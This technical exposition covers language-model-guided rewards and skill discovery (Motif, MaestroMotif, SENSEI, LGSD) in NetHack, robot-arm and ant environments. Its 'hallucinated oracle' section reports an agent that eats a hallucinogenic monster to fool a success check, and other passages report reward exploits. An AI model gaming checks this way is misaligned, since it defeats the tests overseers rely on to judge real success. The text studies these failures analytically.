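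These results cover only half of each prompt. The Gold Collector's improvement was measured in gold, so an agent that collected as much gold but also fought constantly would have scored just as well. The method is also poorly suited to prohibitions. The threshold ε sets the reward for messages the language model ranks low to zero, so the agent isn't penalised for them.

The combat prompt, which didn't specify whom to fight, also had a side effect. Messages about hurting a pet were among the lowest-ranked with the default prompt, but the game's request to confirm an attack on the little dog was among the messages that gained most with the combat prompt.

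### The hallucinated oracle

In NetHack's oracle task, the agent has to find a character called the oracle, who lives at least five levels down. Earlier methods without human demonstrations had made no real progress on it. An agent that combined Motif's reward with a reward for completing the task succeeded about 30% of the time, but Klissarov and colleagues observed that it almost never left the first level.

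The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed and ate the mold. A hallucinating NetHack player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent approached a monster, did not attack it, and waited for it to look like the oracle. The success check only tested whether a neighbouring character looked like the oracle, so it recorded the task as complete.

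The flaw was in this check, not in the language model's verdicts, but the verdicts made it exploitable. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can produce unwanted behaviour together even if each leads to acceptable behaviour alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, adds that earlier algorithms in this environment had not found the exploit either. The researchers guessed that the language model's reward made the agent search deeply enough to encounter rare parts of the game.

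A small change to the prompt, which called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the language model to comment on its uncertainty, removed the behaviour. The agent trained with the new prompt went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. Neither wording concerns hallucination, so a designer comparing the two prompts couldn't have predicted which one would lead to cheating. When the researchers changed the check to require a sober agent, the original prompt also led to real successes, but fewer than before.

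### What the judge needs to know

Motif needs a varied set of messages before training starts. Klissarov and colleagues collected theirs with an agent trained for a billion steps to maximise the game's score, so the method did use a task reward, though only through the data. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, point out that this is circular, because collecting diverse data often requires a workable reward, which the method is supposed to provide.

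ONI has the language model judge messages from the agent's own play during training. The model is much slower than the game, so it labelled only about 810,000 messages in a run of two billion steps, or 0.04%. ONI still matched Motif on NetHack's hardest tasks. In the simplest version, the model marks each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the program looks up the label when the message recurs. This takes little computation, but the agent gets the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds.

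*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested whether comparisons are the best way to get a reward from a language model. The alternatives were asking the model for a score from 0 to 5, having it write reward code, and measuring the similarity between embeddings of a state and a goal, much as ELLM does. The tests covered web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Only comparisons produced a useful reward in all four, and embedding similarity did worst overall.

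The same experiments show that a comparison depends heavily on the model's prior knowledge. When the researchers changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, the resulting reward was only weakly related to good play until they explained the new rules in the prompt. On one robot task, sweeping an object into a hole, an image-text model judged so poorly that the agent succeeded only 15% of the time. Training the model on about 100 captioned pictures of the task improved the result considerably.

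They also replaced Motif's counting rule with a written instruction to the model to avoid repetitive play. For this to work, the model had to compare sequences of events rather than single moments, because such an instruction has no effect on a reward based only on the present. The model also had to keep judging new experience as the agent changed. Performance collapsed when either condition was missing.

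### One reward for each named skill

Motif produces one agent with one style of play. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of methods that build complex behaviour out of skills, presents the same procedure as a way to give every skill its own reward: describe the behaviour, collect the model's preferences and distil them. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, did this for five NetHack skills:

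- The Discoverer explores the current level, fights and collects items, but doesn't use the stairs.
- The Descender goes down.
- The Ascender goes up.
- The Merchant deals with shopkeepers without stealing from them.
- The Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items carry a curse.

The designer writes a sentence or two for each of five skills. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, then compares pairs of game situations once for each skill, which yields a separate reward for each.

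Messages had been enough for a general sense of good play, but in early experiments they gave the language model too little context to judge the skills separately. A message about a newt's corpse, for instance, is the same whether the agent has just gone up or down. Klissarov and colleagues therefore added the dungeon level and the player's experience level, along with the changes over the last 100 steps. The changes matter because a hungry player may have been full a while ago, or may have been fainting and just eaten something. Without the player's statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of its normal level, and leaving out only the changes reduced it by a similar amount.

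Because a reward doesn't determine when a skill should start or stop, a larger version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, writes Python code for this from the designer's instructions. It also writes a program that chooses between skills during training. The program has the agent explore each level, move down and up the dungeon, and switch to the Merchant or Worshipper skill when a shopkeeper or altar is near. One network learns all five skills, and each of its skill vectors corresponds to a named skill from the start of training.

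The skills had to be trained together. When each was trained in separate episodes, most failed to increase their own reward. The Merchant skill, for example, could not learn until another skill had brought the agent to a shop.

For a new task, the large model writes a new program that combines the finished skills, with no further training. The other methods below trained specifically for each task:

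| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Embedding similarity | Task reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Reach the oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers (average number) | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Items checked for curses (average number) | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

A language model that chose every action itself reached the Mines in 0.1% of attempts and scored zero on everything else. MaestroMotif also completed three longer tasks that Motif, embedding similarity and the language model alone never completed. One was to move between the first three levels until the agent had 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then try to quit the game (24.8%). Another was to gain experience on the first level, sell an item and survive another 300 steps (7.1%). The last was to find the Mines,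 eat there when hungry and then travel to the oracle's level (7.9%).

The comparison favours MaestroMotif in one respect, because the same researchers chose both the skills and the tasks, and the Merchant and Worshipper skills exactly fit the shop and altar tasks. To test whether MaestroMotif did better because it had more information, they gave all of its prompts to Motif and to the language model acting alone. Neither improved much, and Motif still reached the Mines in 9% of attempts. MaestroMotif's advantage came from the division into skills, which a person had designed.

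Besides describing the task that involved eating in the Mines, the designer explained in the prompt how the dungeon's branches connect and named the skill that would find food. Even so, the published program records the meal as eaten as soon as it starts the Discoverer, without checking whether the agent has eaten anything. The model tests such programs against a simulation that it also writes, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both.

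### Judging pictures by interest

Motif and MaestroMotif depend on text descriptions provided by the game. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) instead gave pairs of images to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts image input, and asked which was more interesting. They used Motif's loss to distil the answers into a network that scores images.

The agent has a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next and lets the policy practise on imagined events. SENSEI trains this world model to predict the interest score as well, so the agent can estimate how interesting a situation will be before reaching it. Eight further networks predict the next state, and the variance of their predictions measures how uncertain the agent is. With I for predicted interest and D for this disagreement, the reward is

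r = α·I + β·D

The weights depend on whether I is above a threshold Q, a high percentile of recent interest scores. In a task called KeyRoom, Q was the 90th percentile. When I was below Q, the reward was I + 0.1·D, which encouraged the agent to move towards something interesting, such as a key. When I was above Q, the reward was 0.3·I + D, which mainly encouraged the agent to try things with uncertain results, such as picking up the key.

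KeyRoom and KeyChest are small dungeons built from NetHack's parts, where the agent must find a key and open a door or a chest. The third environment, Robodesk, simulates a robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. In both dungeons, over ten runs of 500,000 steps, SENSEI found and used the key more often than Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement alone. At the desk, over three runs of a million steps, SENSEI touched most objects more often than Plan2Explore, which mostly stretched the arm.

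In KeyChest, removing the disagreement term left the agent with only the reward based on GPT-4's judgements. The agent fetched the key, went to the chest and stayed beside it without opening it. GPT-4 had rated standing at a chest with a key as interesting, and opening the chest ended the episode, so the agent could collect no more reward. In the desk environment, the same version interacted only with the drawer, the buttons and one nearby block.

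Sancaktar and colleagues then used the world models to learn the dungeon tasks with a normal task reward. Learning was faster with SENSEI's model than with Plan2Explore's or from scratch. In KeyRoom, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to solve the task reliably, and SENSEI was 10 to 100 times faster. However, SENSEI had already used 500,000 steps to explore and another 500,000 to collect the pictures for GPT-4.

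GPT-4's judgements were noisy. It compared 200,000 pairs from the desk, each from two camera angles because the arm often hid objects, and the researchers kept the 69.7% for which it gave the same answer from both angles. The comparisons cost about $1,200 at the listed prices. In the dungeons, GPT-4 sometimes rejected pictures of the default character, possibly because its horned helmet looked demonic, so the researchers replaced it with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. A hand-written set of rules for what counts as interesting led to more interactions at the desk than GPT-4's judgements did.

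The first pictures also influenced the result, because a judge can only rank behaviour it is shown. When the hand-written rules were the judge, an agent whose pictures came from Plan2Explore concentrated on the cabinet and the upright block, which Plan2Explore had often moved by stretching the arm. Pictures from a method that knew the objects' positions led to more play with the ball, the drawer and the flat block.

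### What the designer fixes

The three methods ask for different decisions in advance:

| Method | What the designer writes | What training produces | How to get a new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | A general taste in play | One policy | Change the prompt, repeat the comparisons and retrain |
| MaestroMotif | A list of skills and when to use them | Five named skills | Describe a task and let the model write a program |
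| SENSEI | A prompt about what is interesting | An exploring policy and a world model | Train a new policy with a task reward |

SENSEI's prompt for the desk listed holding or pushing objects, pressing buttons, opening the drawer and stacking things as interesting, and stretching the arm as uninteresting. In another version, GPT-4 wrote its own description of what would be worth exploring, based on one picture. That agent interacted with the objects about as often, so the list was not necessary for this desk. But both versions also had help from outside the prompt, because the researchers had used their hand-written rules to select pairs that contrasted interesting and dull behaviour.

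MaestroMotif gives the designer the most control over which skills exist, but the agent learns only the skills on the designer's list, whereas reward-free skill discovery uses no such list. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible with any combination of the chosen skills, so the designer has to think of those tasks before training.

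## Measuring the distance between states in words, 2024

Language Guided Skill Discovery (LGSD), which Rho and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, doesn't need a list of skills. Like METRA, it trains an agent to travel as far as possible in many directions, but it measures the distance between two states by how different a language model's descriptions of them are. The designer writes a prompt specifying what the model should describe, and the agent gets no reward for changes that don't alter the description.

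### From a state to a distance

LGSD computes the distance between two states in four steps:

1. A fixed rule writes the numbers in each state as text, for example as a list of the robot's coordinates. The rule adds nothing and leaves nothing out.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments, reads this text together with the designer's prompt. It can reason first, but has to put its final sentence after the word "Description:", and the program keeps only that sentence.
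3. A text embedding model of the Sentence-Transformer type embeds the sentence as e(s).
4. The program compares the two lists:

d_lang(s, s') = 1 − cos(e(s), e(s'))

Rho and colleagues call this the language distance. It is 0 for identical sentences and 1 for embeddings at right angles, and it is never more than 2. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.96, have a distance of 0.04.

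If the language model described the same state in different words on two occasions, the measured distance between the descriptions would be false. Rho and colleagues therefore set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. They also grouped similar states into cells and stored every answer, so the model had to describe each cell only once.

### The training loop

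LGSD uses the same reward, r = (φ(s') − φ(s))ᵀz, and the same alternating updates as CSD and METRA, with the language distance as d:

‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ d_lang(s, s') for every step from s to s'

The skill vector has two numbers for a simulated ant and three for a robot arm. The multiplier λ starts at 300, and PPO trains the policy. LGSD adds two tasks to the loop. At every step, the program obtains the descriptions of s and s' and stores their language distance together with z and e(s). After each batch of episodes, another network, ψ, learns to predict z from e(s).

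Language affects the policy only through φ. Both networks read the state's numbers (39 for the ant and 16 for the arm) and never see a sentence. The language distance does not appear in the reward either, but it limits how much reward a step can bring:

r ≤ ‖z‖ · d_lang(s, s')

Once training is over, the policy runs without the language model.

### A two-stage prompt for a robot arm

LSD's robot arm moved but did not manipulate the object. LGSD's prompt for an arm beside a cube gives the language model the coordinates of the gripper, the cube and the cube's starting point. The model is instructed to output the distance between the gripper and the cube while the cube is at its starting point, and only the cube's x and y coordinates once it has moved.

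Before the first push, a step has a positive language distance only if it changes how far the gripper is from the cube. Rotating the gripper or circling the cube at a constant distance leaves the sentence unchanged and earns no reward. After the first push, the description no longer includes the gripper's position, so the arm can earn more reward only by moving the cube. A designer who chooses state variables for DIAYN or LSD can't make this switch, because the choice applies to the whole episode.

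Rho and colleagues plotted the latent map for six random skills. The steps on the map grew when the cube moved, and the path stopped extending while the cube lay still.

The first description does not favour approaching the cube over backing away, because both change the number in the sentence. In the main test of this prompt, however, Rho and colleagues started the arm as far from the cube as possible. The distance could only shrink at first, so the starting position helped guide the arm towards the cube.

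### Finding a skill from a sentence

A user who wants a particular result after training has to find a z that produces it. LSD and METRA can compute one from the latent map and a goal state g:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

This requires knowing every number in the goal state. Someone who wants a cube in a certain place knows the cube's coordinates but usually not the gripper's final position and angle.

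The network ψ avoids this problem by working from a description. During training it receives the embedding of each state's description and adjusts its output to minimise

‖ψ(e(s)) − z‖²

where z is the skill vector that led the agent to that state. Afterwards the user writes a sentence such as "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]", the program embeds it, and ψ returns a z for the policy. The agent needs no further training for that goal.

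These formulas have two limitations that Rho and colleagues don't discuss. The first is that squared error trains ψ to predict an average. If the skills (1, 0) and (−1, 0) pass equally often through states with the same description, the best prediction is (0, 0), which may produce neither behaviour. ψ therefore works best for descriptions that only a few similar skills reach.

The second is that the length of z can't specify where to stop. Doubling z doubles every reward, so the same behaviour is best for z and 2z. A skill that passes through the goal is also rewarded for continuing in the same direction, so something else has to stop the agent when it arrives.

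### A worked example: the northern half of a plane

One of LGSD's prompts is meant to keep the ant in the northern half of a plane. The language model gives the ant's x and y coordinates if y is 0 or more. If y is negative, the model writes only that the robot is in the southern area.

In this example with invented distances, the ant starts at (0, 0), moves one metre per step, and has a skill vector z of length 1. The language distance is 0.02 between neighbouring northern positions and 0.30 between the southern sentence and every northern one.

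| Step | Descriptions | Language distance | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) to (0, 6) | Two different positions | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0, −5) to (0, −6) | The southern sentence twice | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (0, −1) | A position, then the southern sentence | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For a step within the south, the constraint becomes ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ 0, so the map has to place both states at the same point and the reward is zero for every z. The entire southern half therefore shrinks to one point on the map. The ant can earn up to 2.00 by walking 100 metres north but at most 0.30 by walking 100 metres south, all of it on the first step.

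With this prompt, the ant gets no reward for moving around in the south, but it can enter without penalty. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states, so an ant that cuts through the south and comes out at (30, 0) receives exactly as much as one that stays in the north all the way there. With discounting, the route through the south lowers the return only if it delays later rewards.

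If φ places the southern point in the direction of z, the ant's first step south across the border earns as much reward as 15 steps north. An ant that can walk well earns more by walking a long way north. Early in training, when the ant can barely walk, crossing the border might earn it the most reward it can get.

These are consequences of the definitions, not findings by Rho and colleagues, whose trained ants did stay in the intended half. The consequences matter to a designer who cannot accept even one entry into the south.

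### Sentences that differ only in their numbers

The northern sentences are identical except for the coordinates, and text embeddings handle numbers badly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a stake of 20% or 5%. A model passed if its embedding of the question was closer to its embedding of the correct answer than to that of the wrong one.

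The average accuracy was 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. MiniLM-L6, a small model in the Sentence-Transformer collection, scored between 49.0% and 52.5% depending on how the numbers were written.

Deng and colleagues tested whether embeddings reflect "over" and "under", but LGSD does not require this. It compares only successive states, so sentences with very different coordinates do not have to be further apart than sentences with similar ones. LGSD just needs the embedding to change when the agent moves to a new cell.

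Uneven changes could still distort the skills. If going from 9 to 10 changes the embedding more than going from 8 to 9, the map can stretch that step further and give the agent more reward for it. The skills would then favour places where the text changes a lot for reasons unrelated to walking. The network ψ depends more on the numbers, since it has to recover a direction from them, but it trains on the full embedding and may extract information that a cosine comparison misses.

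### Why LGSD constrains only successive states

A proper distance has to meet three conditions: the distance from a state to itself is zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). A function that meets all three but can give a distance of zero between different states is a pseudometric.

The language distance meets the first two conditions but not the triangle inequality. If the embeddings of three sentences point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the language distance from the first sentence to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle sentence are about 0.29 each, or about 0.59 in total.

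Park and colleagues had already shown for CSD that constraining with an invalid distance is equivalent to constraining with a valid one. Rho and colleagues adapt this proof. Like METRA, they apply the constraint only to adjacent states, where the agent can get from one to the other in a single step.

Suppose the agent can travel from x to y through the states s₀ = x, s₁, …, s_n = y. Then

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ Σ ‖φ(s_i) − φ(s_{i+1})‖ ≤ Σ d_lang(s_i, s_{i+1})

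The first inequality holds because a straight line on the map is never longer than a detour. The second applies the constraint to every step. Since this is true of any path the agent can follow, it is also true of the path with the smallest total. Rho and colleagues define a new distance as that total:

d̃(x, y) = the smallest sum of language distances along any path from x to y

with d̃(x, x) = 0. (If there are infinitely many paths, the smallest sum is the value that the sums can approach but not go below.) The triangle inequality holds for d̃ because a path from x to w followed by a path from w to y is itself a path from x to y, and the smallest total can't be larger than the total for that one.

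Limiting the constraint to adjacent states has two further benefits that Rho and colleagues don't mention. One is that the maximum language distance of 2 doesn't cap the reward. If the constraint covered all pairs of states, no two points on the map could be more than 2 apart, and the reward would have a ceiling, much as DIAYN's does. When it covers only adjacent states, two points can be as far apart as the sum of the language distances along the path between them, which can exceed 2. In the ant example, 150 steps north add up to 3.

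Constraining only states one step apart also protects against chance similarities. An embedding model may place the positions [1, 12] and [11, 2] close together because the sentences describing them share most of their characters. If the constraint applied to all pairs, the map would have to keep these two positions close as well. LGSD never compares them, because the ant can't get from one to the other in a single step.

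### Moves that the agent cannot undo

Rho and colleagues write that the symmetry of d̃ follows trivially from the symmetry of the language distance. Their proof has a gap, because the agent may be able to take a step in only one direction, even though the language distance is the same in both.

A robot on a ledge might drop to the floor in one step with a language distance of 0.4, but have to climb a ramp in ten steps of 0.1 each to return. The smallest total is 0.4 on the way down and 1.0 on the way up, so d̃ is not symmetric and is not a pseudometric. Without the ramp, the distance back up would be infinite. LGSD's ant simulation contains a move that cannot be reversed, because an episode ends as soon as the ant's torso drops below 0.31 metres, so a fallen ant has no path back to standing.

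The proof works if paths can use every possible step in either direction, even when the agent can take it in only one. Both ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖ and d_lang(s, s') are symmetric, so a limit on the drop is also a limit on the climb, and the chain of inequalities still holds. Every path can now be reversed, which makes the new distance symmetric too. In the example it is 0.4 in both directions, and φ has to obey this limit with or without a ramp. States that no path connects are infinitely far apart, so the new distance is a pseudometric in the wider sense that allows infinite values.

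Neither the gap nor the repair changes how LGSD trains, because the algorithm uses only the constraint on single steps. The repair matters for working out which behaviours the agent can be rewarded for. The original proof for CSD avoids the gap by giving each link the smaller of the distances in its two directions and allowing paths between any states, whether or not an agent could follow them. Park and colleagues warn that this may be a poor fit for environments with many irreversible moves, since a hard climb counts as easy if the drop back down is easy.

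### The south as a shortcut

Under the repaired distance, describing a whole region in one sentence also has a side effect. In the ant example, every step within the south has a distance of zero, so crossing the south adds nothing to a path's length. The effect extends to the part of the plane where the designer wants varied behaviour. Like the repair, the calculation below is deduced from LGSD's constraint and does not come from Rho and colleagues.

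Take two northern states on the border, A at (−50, 0) and B at (50, 0). Through the north, the path from A to B has 100 steps of 0.02, for a total of 2.00. Through the south, the path costs 0.30 to enter, nothing to cross and 0.30 to leave:

‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖ ≤ 0.30 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.60

On the map, A and B can't be more than 0.60 apart, however far apart they are on the plane. An ant that walks east along the border from (0, 0) can therefore earn at most 0.60, which it may reach after 30 metres. If it walks north, it can keep earning 0.02 per metre.

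The shortcut also affects the directions in between. An ant that has walked 100 metres at 30 degrees to the border is 50 metres north of it. Without the shortcut, its maximum reward would be 2.00, but the path through the south has a length of only 0.60 plus 50 steps of 0.02, so the maximum is 1.60. At 100 metres from the start, the shortcut reduces the maximum reward for every direction within about 44 degrees of the border.

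A designer can't easily remove this effect by rewording the southern sentence. Making it less like the northern ones increases the distance added by entering and leaving the south, so the shortcut matters less, but the agent can then earn more reward by crossing the border. Making it more like them reduces that reward but makes the shortcut shorter.

In practice, how strongly the limit applies depends on where the agent goes, because LGSD enforces the constraint only on steps it has recorded. If the ant has never crossed the south between two border points, no recorded steps force φ to map the south to a single point, although the network may generalise from the parts of the south that the ant has visited. An agent that stays out of the south therefore avoids some of the shortcut's effect on the map.

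### Two versions of the constraint

The main text of Rho and colleagues' paper limits the length of a step on the map, ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖, to the language distance, d_lang, but their pseudocode limits the square of that length. The pseudocode therefore allows steps of up to √d_lang, which is much larger than d_lang when d_lang is small. Park and colleagues' pseudocode for METRA also squares the length, but this makes no difference because the limit there is 1.

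The squared version happens to correct the flaw in the language distance. For two embeddings a and b, scaled to length 1,

√(1 − cos(a, b)) = ‖a − b‖ / √2

This is the straight-line distance between the embeddings divided by a constant, so it satisfies the triangle inequality without any detour through paths.

The two versions also behave differently when a large change consists of many small ones. Suppose an embedding turns through 90 degrees in equal steps:

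| Number of steps | Total of d_lang | Total of √d_lang |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 1.11 |

For small angles, the language distance is roughly proportional to the square of the angle, so if a step is split in half, each half has a quarter of the original distance and the total is halved. In the main text's version, an agent that changes its description gradually would therefore earn almost nothing for it. The totals for the squared version barely change when steps are split. Real embeddings don't turn smoothly as a robot moves, and grouping states into cells prevents the text from changing in ever smaller steps. Even so, the size of the cells would affect how far apart two places are in the main text's version.

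With the squared version, the invented distances in the ant example become limits of about 0.14 for a step north and 0.55 for crossing the border. Stepping into the south then counts for about 4 steps north instead of 15. But the shortcut takes effect sooner, and an ant walking east along the border reaches its maximum after about 8 metres instead of 30.

Steps south also now produce some movement on the map, because the penalty for a very small movement is tiny. If the skills that take a southern step have an average z of length 1, the optimal movement in φ is 1/(2λ) in the direction of that average. With λ at its starting value of 300, this movement is about 0.0017, or roughly 1% of the movement for a step north.

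### A valid distance need not be a meaningful one

Rho and colleagues state their theorem for any function with non-negative values, and the proof uses nothing about language except that identical sentences have a distance of zero and that the order of the two sentences does not matter. If the program ignored the embeddings and assigned a fixed random number between 0 and 2 to each pair of different sentences, the same proof, with the same repair, would yield a pseudometric, and the agent would learn skills that travel far according to those numbers.

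The theorem therefore guarantees that the latent map has a consistent geometry, but not that states far apart on it would seem different to a person. LGSD avoids the formal flaw in ELLM's reward, but only experiments can show whether its rewards are more sensible, which depends on the prompt, the language model and the embedding.

The method also depends on what the program can describe in words. Yang and colleagues note that LGSD requires exact information about the state, which a simulator provides but a camera does not. The number of descriptions is another obstacle. A plane divided into 100 by 100 cells needs at most 10,000. Including the ant's eight joint angles, with ten values for each, would raise the number of possible descriptions to a trillion. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) concede in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, which has the same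 first author as LGSD, that describing all the states an agent explores becomes increasingly impractical for more complex bodies.

They nevertheless kept the language distance to measure diversity after training. Gemini 3.6 Flash describes the behaviour in videos of each finished skill, and the score is the average distance between the embedded descriptions across all pairs of skills. This needs only a few descriptions per skill, and a video can show a punch or a turn that a single position would not. The score still depends on the model's wording, so two similar movements can count as different if they are described in different terms.

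## What the prompts of Language Guided Skill Discovery controlled

LGSD is meant to let a designer change what an agent learns by changing a prompt. Rho and colleagues tested this most directly with the simulated ant. They trained four agents on an open floor, each with a prompt for a different half of it (northern, southern, eastern or western). For each agent, they drew 150 random skill vectors and plotted the paths the ant took.

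### Half a floor and half a table

With each prompt, the ant's paths spread over the intended half of the floor and stayed there. Distance-maximising methods without guidance usually send an ant in all directions, so the prompts clearly made a difference. The paths appear to follow the prompts well and remain diverse, but Rho and colleagues judged this from the plots and did not report how much time the ants spent in the wrong half. Each new region also required training a new agent.

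Rho and colleagues repeated the test with a robot arm that pushes a cube on a table, again with one prompt for each half. The arm pushed the cube into the intended half but did not reach all of it. They attributed this to exploration. An ant walks the same way wherever it is on the floor, so once it can walk it can go anywhere. Pushing a cube a long way often requires the arm to change its points of contact and the force it applies. To push the cube north and then west, for example, the gripper has to let go, move round to the east side and push from there.

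If they are right, the prompt worked as intended in both tests. A prompt determines which changes can earn a reward, but the agent still has to learn how to make them.

### Moving a cube further than five other methods

In the next experiment, the prompt allowed the arm to push the cube in any direction, and the arm started as far from the cube as possible. Rho and colleagues compared LGSD with DIAYN, LSD, CSD, METRA and DADS, a later method that, like DIAYN, maximises mutual information. They trained each method four times, then sampled 200 skills.

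The cube moved further on average with LGSD than with any of the other five methods. LGSD also had the highest state coverage, the number of one-centimetre squares of table that the cube entered. The two measures are related, since a cube that travels half a metre in a straight line enters about 50 squares. But 200 skills that all pushed the cube along the same line would still cover only those 50, so coverage also reflects how much the skills vary in direction.

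LSD, CSD and METRA moved the cube, but DIAYN and DADS did not. In the CSD paper's tests, LSD had moved the arm but not the object, so its failure there evidently depended on the set-up.

### Goals given in words

Rho and colleagues also tested ψ, the network that turns a description into a skill vector. They gave the arm six goals written as sentences, such as "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]", and the arm pushed the cube to the target positions without further training. The ant walked to goals stated the same way.

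The wording of these goals differs slightly from the training descriptions, which give the cube's "x, y position", so the embedding seems robust to some rephrasing. But the user still has to know the coordinates, and could instead enter them directly into a network trained on positions. A request such as "put the cube near the edge" would have been a harder test of language.

After training, the researchers also gave the ant two navigation tasks. These test whether the skills are useful for travel, but not whether they differ in other ways.

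### Prompts that work like programs

The published prompt for the northern half of the floor defines south as a y-coordinate below 0 and gives the exact sentence to return in each half. Because south is defined by a number, the task doesn't require understanding the word. The model only has to compare y with zero, copy two coordinates and ignore everything else. Two lines of code could produce the same sentences without a language model. The arm's prompts have the same form but add one calculation, the distance between the gripper and the cube.

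The language model does behave differently from code in two places, once for the better and once for the worse. The prompt for pushing the cube north contains three rules:

1. If the cube's y-coordinate is below 0, say that the cube is in the south.
2. If it is 0 or more, give the cube's position.
3. If the cube is still at its starting point, give the gripper's distance from it.

The starting point is at y = 0, so rules 2 and 3 both apply there. A program that used the first matching rule would always report the cube's position, and the arm would get no reward for approaching the cube. In the published example, GPT-4 Turbo gave the distance, as the designers intended. It treated the more specific rule as an exception, as a person probably would have.

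The prompt for pushing the cube in any direction specifies a sentence about "the cube's" position, but in the published answer the model wrote "the object's" position. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model repeat its answer to the same input, but does not guarantee the same noun for the next state, as filling in a template with code would. If the model wrote "cube" for one position and "object" for the neighbouring one, the language distance would include the change of noun, and the agent could earn a reward for it.

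One example in the paper may have required more knowledge. An illustration shows the arm handling only the two edible objects out of four, a banana and a can of meat. If the prompt asked for edible objects without naming them, the language model had to know which ones people eat, which a rule about coordinates doesn't specify. But the paper doesn't include this prompt or report a success rate. Even then, a designer could ask the model once about each of the four objects and write the answers into a rule.

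### Language, the designer's knowledge and the simulator

The arm's state contains 16 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the cube and the gripper, and the gripper's width. Both measures of success depend on only two, the cube's x and y coordinates. LGSD's prompt singles out these two as soon as the cube has moved. Rho and colleagues gave the other five methods all 16 numbers to avoid using human knowledge to select variables. But the prompt also contains human knowledge about which variables matter, so LGSD had help that the other methods lacked.

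This help could explain much of LGSD's lead. In the earlier tests of CSD, most methods could move an object only when given its position alone. The same restriction might not have been enough here, because the arm started far away and the cube's position does not change until the gripper touches it. LGSD's prompt avoids this problem by switching from the gripper's distance to the cube's position, but a designer could write that switch as code too.

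The switch probably also works as a bonus for the first push, when the description changes from a sentence about a distance to a sentence about a position. This change is likely to produce a larger language distance than a new number in the same sentence would, so the map can place the states before and after the push further apart. This rewards the arm for the event that is hardest to reach, though the designers may not have intended it.

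Other parts of the results come from the simulator and from how the program processes states. The ant's prompt doesn't mention posture, but a fall ends the episode, which discourages rolling whichever method trains the ant. Upright walking is therefore no evidence that the prompt worked. The arm's starting position also contributed to its results.

Grouping states into cells and storing the answers saved money, but it also affected the reward. A small movement of the cube within a cell doesn't change the description, so the size of the cells determines how far the cube must move before the arm can earn any reward. The designer sets that size as a number rather than in words.

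A set of intermediate versions could separate these influences:

| Version | Source of the descriptions | Measure of distance | Variables that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGSD as published | GPT-4 Turbo | Sentence embeddings | Gripper's distance, then cube's position |
| Templates | Code with the same rules | Sentence embeddings | Gripper's distance, then cube's position |
| Coded distance | None | Differences between the numbers, plus a fixed bonus for the first push | Gripper's distance, then cube's position |
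| Other methods, restricted | None | Each method's own | Cube's position |
| Other methods as published | None | Each method's own | All 16 numbers |

Each row removes one component from the one above: first the language model, then the embedding, then the switch between variables, and finally the choice of variables. The published results cover only the top and bottom rows. The top two rows would very probably score about the same, since templates would produce almost the same sentences as GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison between the second and third rows is more interesting, because embeddings handle numbers badly and plain subtraction might well work better.

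Some evidence suggests that a rule in code is enough to steer the ant. In FoG, a method by Yang and colleagues, a language model wrote a scoring rule once, as code, and the ant also learned to stay out of the south. FoG uses the rule differently, so this result can't replace the second row of the table, but the method doesn't need a model to describe each new cell.

In the published prompts, the designer chose to treat moving the cube as more important than rotating the gripper. To find out what a language model's knowledge adds, researchers would have to remove the thresholds from the prompt. They could instead ask for a description of what the robot is doing, without specifying what to include. If the arm still learned to push the cube, the emphasis on the cube would have come from the model.

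### Coverage is not meaning

Rho and colleagues wanted to increase "semantic diversity", meaning that skills should differ in ways that matter to people. But they measured how far the cube moved and how many squares it entered, and someone watching the 200 skills might describe them all as pushing a cube.

Coverage remains the usual measure, partly because it is easy to compute and compare. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) still counts the squares of floor that the robot enters across 48 sampled skills. For the ant, it counts only squares within 30 units of the centre in each direction, since the later tasks never require the ant to go further. This makes coverage more relevant to those tasks, but a robot still gets the same credit for a square whether it crawls or runs there.

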